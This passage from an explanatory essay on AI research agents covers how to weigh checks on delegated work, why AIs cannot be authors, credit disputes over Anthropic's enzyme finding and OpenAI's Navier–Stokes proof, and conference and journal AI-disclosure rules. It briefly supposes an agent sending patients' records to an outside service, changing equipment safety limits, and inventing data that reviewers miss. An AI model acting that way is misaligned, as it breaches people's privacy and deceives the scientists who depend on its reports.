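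*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) takes a stricter view, finding that the risks to people grow as users cede more control. That is a good reason for caution when an agent can operate equipment or access private data. It is a weaker reason when an agent can only search for formal proofs, because a checker can reject its mistakes with almost no effort.

### A literature review, a data analysis and a laboratory protocol

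The figures below are invented, but they show how the rule applies to three common tasks.

| Task | Possible error | Chance of error | Share a check catches | Hours lost if missed | Check worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | A cited paper does not support the claim | 20% | 90% | 30 | 5.4 hours |
| Literature review | An important contrary paper is missing | 20% | 40% | 100 | 8 hours |
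| Data analysis | The method or the data are wrong | 20% | 70% | 100 | 14 hours |
| Laboratory protocol | A step ruins the samples | 5% | 80% | 1,000 | 40 hours |

A scientist can easily catch a false citation in a literature review by opening the paper, but nothing in the text shows that a relevant paper is missing. Several scientists in the Ai2 interviews worried about tools that retrieve only studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. It makes sense for the scientist to let an agent search and summarize freely, open the papers behind the main claims, and then run a separate search for evidence against the conclusion. If the review is only a starting point for the scientist's own reading, a few spot checks may be enough. If it will help decide which drug patients receive, missing a paper could do far more harm than losing 100 hours.

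A data analysis gives the checker more to work with, because other people can rerun the code and repeat the audit steps described earlier. Asking the agent for a plan before it writes any code can catch a wrong method when it is easiest to fix. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of an agent for analysing complex scientific data, participants accepted the agent's help as long as it gave references, described its steps and let them step in. They also found that its implementation plans made its reasoning easier to review. Someone still has to run the code, because the study shows what makes people comfortable with the agent, not what makes an analysis correct.

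If an agent sends patients' records to an outside service, checking its work afterwards cannot undo the breach of privacy. The laboratory should therefore restrict in advance which files the agent can open, however reliable its statistical analyses have been.

The laboratory protocol has the lowest chance of error in the table but justifies the most checking, because a mistake can destroy samples that took months to prepare. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories and in the field. Some considered their physical set-ups too high-stakes to risk an AI error, including a neuroscientist whose experiments involve surgically implanting sensors in rodents' brains.

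Some protocol errors should be left out of the formula because no number of saved hours would compensate for the harm. Waste water from an electroplating workshop may contain cyanide, and adding hydrochloric acid to it, the first step in the example used throughout, could release a deadly gas. A chemist should read the protocol before the equipment runs it. The equipment should also have limits on temperature and on which chemicals it can combine, and the agent should not be able to change those limits.

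Within those limits, the laboratory can reduce the loss from an error as well as the chance of missing one. It might have the robot rehearse the steps with plain water, then treat a single tube, then the full batch. If a faulty step ruins the first of a hundred tubes, the scientist loses an afternoon but still has the other 99 samples. After enough successful batches of the same kind, the agent could start routine ones without asking, but a chemist should review the protocol again if it involves a new reagent or a new type of sample.

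## Assigning responsibility, credit and disclosure

Even a laboratory that delegates carefully will sometimes publish an agent's mistake. Suppose it reports that the waste water is free of lead, the workshop discharges the water, and the report is wrong. Someone has to answer questions, correct the paper and perhaps explain why nobody read the agent's log. In science, this is the job of the authors, who take responsibility for a paper as well as credit. An AI agent can do much of the work that normally earns credit, but it can't take responsibility for any of it.

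### Whether an AI can be an author

Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, several papers listed it as a coauthor, and most publishers then banned AI authors. In October 2026, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock reconsidered AI authorship in *Frontiers in Genetics* because agents can now do far more of the research than a chatbot could.

In their view, people are morally responsible for an action if they caused it, had a duty connected with it, and are moral agents. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but we don't blame the child, who is too young to act on moral principles. We might blame the parent, who had a duty to watch. An AI research agent is in the child's position. A moral agent must understand its duties and have an inner motivation to fulfil them, and the three authors see too little evidence that present systems have what this requires, such as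 consciousness, self-awareness or the capacity for guilt. An AI cannot be an author because it can neither take responsibility for a paper nor consent to its publication, and authors must do both.

Philosophers disagree about moral agency, and a future AI system might have it. But that possibility is not a reason to treat current systems as moral agents, just as the likelihood that an eight-year-old will become an adult does not entitle the child to vote now.

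Editors can reach the same conclusion without settling what consciousness is. An editor who finds an impossible number in a paper three years after publication needs someone who can search the old files and has something to lose by refusing. By then the developer may have withdrawn the model. *Navigating the new frontier*, a review of AI in stroke care, reports that the main bodies for publication ethics and medical editing (COPE and the ICMJE) also base their ban on AI authorship on accountability.

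Pennock and his coauthors go further and reject the name "AI scientist". They describe science as a social activity whose members share values such as honesty and openness, and argue that a system without moral agency cannot be a trustworthy member. This argument is less convincing because it depends on defining scientists by their membership of a community. King defines them by what they do, so he could accept everything the paper says about moral agency and still call the robot Adam a scientist.

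The best argument against the ban on AI authors is that it can leave a paper with no eligible author. Suppose an agent plans the ion tests, runs them, interprets the results and writes the draft, and a chemist suggests a few changes. The ban excludes the agent, and the chemist has done too little to qualify. If the chemist signs anyway, readers will credit a person with work that a machine did. Some scholars would therefore name the AI as an author and keep people answerable for the whole paper. They could add that human authors don't answer for everything in their papers either, as in Hardwig's example of the physics paper with 99 authors.

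The three authors reply that people should contribute more from the start. Failing that, someone could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, though they concede that adding such work afterwards is "less than ideal". Such work could also become a formality that people go through to get their names on a paper. But the reply does not show that the AI should be listed as an author. An editor can question each of the 99 physicists about their own part and hold them to their answers, and nobody can do that with an agent. The paper could instead name the chemist as the person who answers for it and state plainly that an agent did nearly everything else. The drawback is that a list of authors would no longer show how much each person had done, and hiring committees would have to find that out another way.

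### The duties of human users

If the AI cannot answer for the work, its users must, and Pennock and his coauthors give them three duties. The first is oversight, which means staying involved throughout and treating the agent like a graduate student who will make mistakes and need criticism. They respond to the objection that this defeats the purpose of a machine designed to work alone by saying that speed should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability. They do expect that some routine work, such as carbon dating, may one day need much less supervision.

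The second duty is disclosure. A paper should state what the agent contributed, for example whether it designed the experiments or only ran them, and give the system's name, version and training data. Few users could give the training data, because the companies behind the leading models reveal little about it.

The third is accountability after publication. Users should answer questions, share data and code, correct errors and respond to allegations of misconduct. If the agent invents data, the user is responsible. The three authors recognize that this is harsher than the usual treatment of a professor whose student cheats. But the university can hold the student responsible, whereas nobody would answer for the agent if the user did not. US federal rules already allow a finding of misconduct against someone who was reckless but did not mean to deceive, and the authors consider it reckless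 to use AI for research without reviewing its output.

It is harder to say how much review is enough, since no user will read all the code behind a long run of a system such as Kosmos. A chemist who submits an agent's draft without reading it is clearly reckless. One who reran the main analysis, checked a sample of the log and still missed an invented value seems at most negligent. If universities punished both alike, careful people would stop using agents or stop admitting it. The three authors agree that institutions need clear guidance on what counts as reckless, since charging someone over an AI's misconduct would be unprecedented.

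They also suggest giving each agent an identifier, like the ORCID numbers that distinguish human researchers. If several papers by users of one agent contained the same kind of error, other laboratories could trace the error to that agent. This would work only if the identifier recorded updates, because a developer can change a model without changing its name.

### The CRISPR-like enzymes

Even an honest user cannot disclose what the agent's developer keeps private, as two disputes in September 2026 showed. The first concerned enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that Claude had found a type of reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA) associated with an array of repeated DNA sequences. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, now used in gene editing, as a similar pattern of repeats.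 About 950 agents had searched for 21 hours, and Anthropic said they worked "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputed this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team at the University of Copenhagen had studied the same enzymes for four years. A caption in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times, adds that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from those conversations, but in CNN's October report on the controversy he did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

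Anthropic denies learning from Mestre's conversations. It told The New York Times that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them. The match alone is weak evidence of copying, because the two groups could have found the same pattern independently. Both were studying DNA that already existed, and a thorough search of the same data should turn up the same repeats.

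Anthropic's wording makes it hard to judge how much the AI did. Its announcement says Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, but also describes a new way of working in which agents collaborate with people at every step. Human scientists did all the laboratory work. Biologists also questioned whether finding the pattern was a discovery at all. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, cites one biologist's view that spotting an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. Nobody at Anthropic knew what these enzymes did when it made the announcement (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*), so on this view most of the credit was still to be earned.

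Mestre said that he would stop using Claude.

### The Navier–Stokes complaint

The second dispute is about the origin of a method, not the correctness of a result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had collaborated privately on related equations for almost a year. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they used Claude and OpenAI's Codex heavily and had a breakthrough on 15 August. They did not claim the basic idea, which Buckmaster credits to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing flows that blow up under an outside force. Those forces were rough, and Buckmaster and Alpöge extended the approach to smooth ones.

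OpenAI says its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. By its account, the model's agents had a proof for Navier–Stokes by 5 September, also with a smooth force. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue an approach it learned about from his work, and whether the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex had reached the model. Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

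OpenAI says it did not access either man's user data, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". At first the company said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. According to Live Science, it has also said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. That period covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the year, when the two were already using AI tools on the project. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that no evidence proves their private work trained the model.

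The disputed hint could be very small. The official statement of the problem can be settled in four ways, two of which allow an outside force. Buckmaster argues that almost nobody else was pursuing the route with a force, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. But the statement includes that route, and a company with 10,000 agents can try every option. Buckmaster also says OpenAI told him that its team had started on the version without a force. If so, whether the hint played a part depends largely on why the team switched.

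Rumours alone helped OpenAI, because people search harder for a solution when they believe one is within reach. That does not amount to taking a method, but it deserved acknowledgement, and OpenAI did disclose it. The manuscript, however, lists only "OPENAI" as its author. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay signed by "a worried Belgian researcher", objects that this hides what the company's staff, its agents and earlier mathematicians each contributed. A company, unlike a model, can answer for a paper, but when it is the only listed author, readers don't know whom to ask about a particular step.

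### Records that could settle such disputes

A proof checker can certify the Navier–Stokes theorem, but an investigator would need other records to learn where the ideas came from.

| Question | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| Did people steer the agents? | Every prompt and human message, with times, and the agents' traces |
| Did private conversations enter the training data? | A dated list of the data used, including anything derived from user sessions |
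| Did the company's researchers read a user's drafts? | Logs of who opened which accounts |
| Who had the idea first? | Dated drafts, notebooks and proof files from both sides |

For the enzymes, the prompts matter most, since Mestre suspects human guidance. If the prompts told the agents to look for repeats near reverse transcriptases, people supplied much of the idea. If they asked only for anything unusual, Anthropic's description is fair. For Navier–Stokes, an investigator could search the traces for the first serious attempt with an outside force and read what came just before it, which might show that an agent tried every option in the problem statement or that a person told it where to look.

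The training data would be harder to interpret, because finding one of Buckmaster's drafts there would not prove that it made a difference. Investigators could give the problem to an earlier version of the model, trained before the draft existed. If that version chose the same route, the draft was not needed. If it failed, it might have done so just because it was a weaker model.

The companies hold most of these records, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose. An independent auditor could inspect the records without publishing users' conversations or trade secrets. Researchers can also protect themselves by publishing a draft's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, before giving the draft to an AI. They can later use the hash to prove that the draft existed by that date, and publishing it doesn't reveal the draft's contents. They can also check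 whether their account settings allow the company to train on their data. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, but that people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out.

*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter three days after OpenAI's announcement. They objected that the AI companies put competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on mathematical understanding.

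### Conference rules

Conferences face a more immediate problem, which is that people can now submit results they do not understand. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted new rules for its 2027 meeting after what it calls intense debates among the 99 members of its selection committee. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee describes them as experiments:

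- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Every author must be human, and reviewers see the authors' names.
- The submitted papers are public. This should discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. The committee suggests an "AI methodology" paragraph in every paper, even if the authors used none.

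The 2025 and 2026 meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027. In November, STOC's public list contained 1,665. AI is the most likely reason for the doubling, since other conferences in the field also grew sharply, but the count does not show how many of the papers AI helped to write. No one can say how many there would have been without the limit of five papers per author. Such a limit can do little if the number of authors grows, since 333 people each submitting five solo papers could have filled the entire list.

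ICLR, the machine-learning conference, also limits how many papers each author can submit. By STOC's count, it received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. Each author may submit 20 papers, but only one if they have never published at a major AI conference. The lower limit should stop people from flooding the conference under new names, but the burden falls on beginners.

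The video is a more original idea because it tests the author rather than the paper. An author must appear on screen, although AI may help prepare the slides. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but it would be feasible, since watching each one once would take about 700 hours in total, or seven hours per committee member.

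A recorded talk is still a fairly weak test. The committee worries about speakers who cannot answer basic questions, but viewers cannot question a recorded speaker, and an author could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Ten minutes of live questions would reveal more but take longer to organize. Publishing the names may also lead reviewers to favour people they have heard of. FOCS, a similar conference, has not yet decided what to do. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are collecting opinions on its review process and format through the *FOCS community survey* until 4 January 2027.

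STOC's rules don't require authors to submit the agent's traces. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both traces and code for AI-generated research. Their detector found methodological faults far more reliably with both than with the paper alone. Mathematicians can check a proof without its history, so traces would mainly help them in disputes over credit. In experimental sciences, traces would also reveal discarded runs. But traces can contain patients' data or somebody's unpublished ideas, so journals would probably have to restrict access to them, as STOC does with its videos.

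### Journal policies on disclosure

Journals mostly rely on authors to report how they used AI. *AI and authorship*, a September 2026 statement of norms, asks for each tool's name, version, maker, dates of use and tasks performed. Authors must also check every AI-assisted citation, number and conclusion, and they alone are accountable.

Policies agree that AI cannot be an author, but not on what authors need to disclose. STOC does not require researchers to disclose that they used a chatbot only to correct grammar, whereas *Navigating the new frontier* says they should. Disclosures also vary in detail. In the Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), the editors disclose that they used Google Gemini to turn their own detailed outlines into prose, which they then substantially revised. But the note gives neither a version nor a date, so it would not satisfy *AI and authorship*.

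No editor can reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text, so a dishonest author can ignore a disclosure rule. Pennock and his coauthors reply that editors could never reliably detect human ghostwriters either, and that this did not make ghostwriting acceptable. A disclosure rule also gives an institution clear grounds to act if the truth comes out later. The rule will work better if honest authors are not penalized for following it, because authors will learn not to mention an agent if reviewers mark down every paper that does.

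### The effect on new scientists

A first theorem used to be good evidence that a student could do mathematics. If a model can supply the theorem, the student needs another way to show that ability, and may wonder whether a career in mathematics is still worthwhile. Buckmaster thought this mattered more than his own results. He wrote that a mathematician and a language model could now do in a month what he and Alpöge had done, and that the field would have to reconsider how it trains students and assigns credit.

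Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of between five and six points, so chance cannot explain so large a majority. Selection might explain some of it, because people who are anxious about AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. The 70% also does not measure how far anyone's chances fell. A student who went from 90% sure of staying to 85% counts the same as one who went from 90% to 10%. And the answers are predictions about a career, made during a few very unusual weeks.

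Almost everyone replied before OpenAI released its October collection of results, so the survey probably missed the reaction to it. Asking the same people again in a year would show how many had left, and whether they left because of AI or the shortage of permanent jobs for mathematicians, which began long before AI.

People who run laboratories will also influence the outcome. Pennock and his coauthors say that a scientist who pays for an agent instead of hiring a person should consider the effect on the scientific workforce, especially on entry-level jobs.
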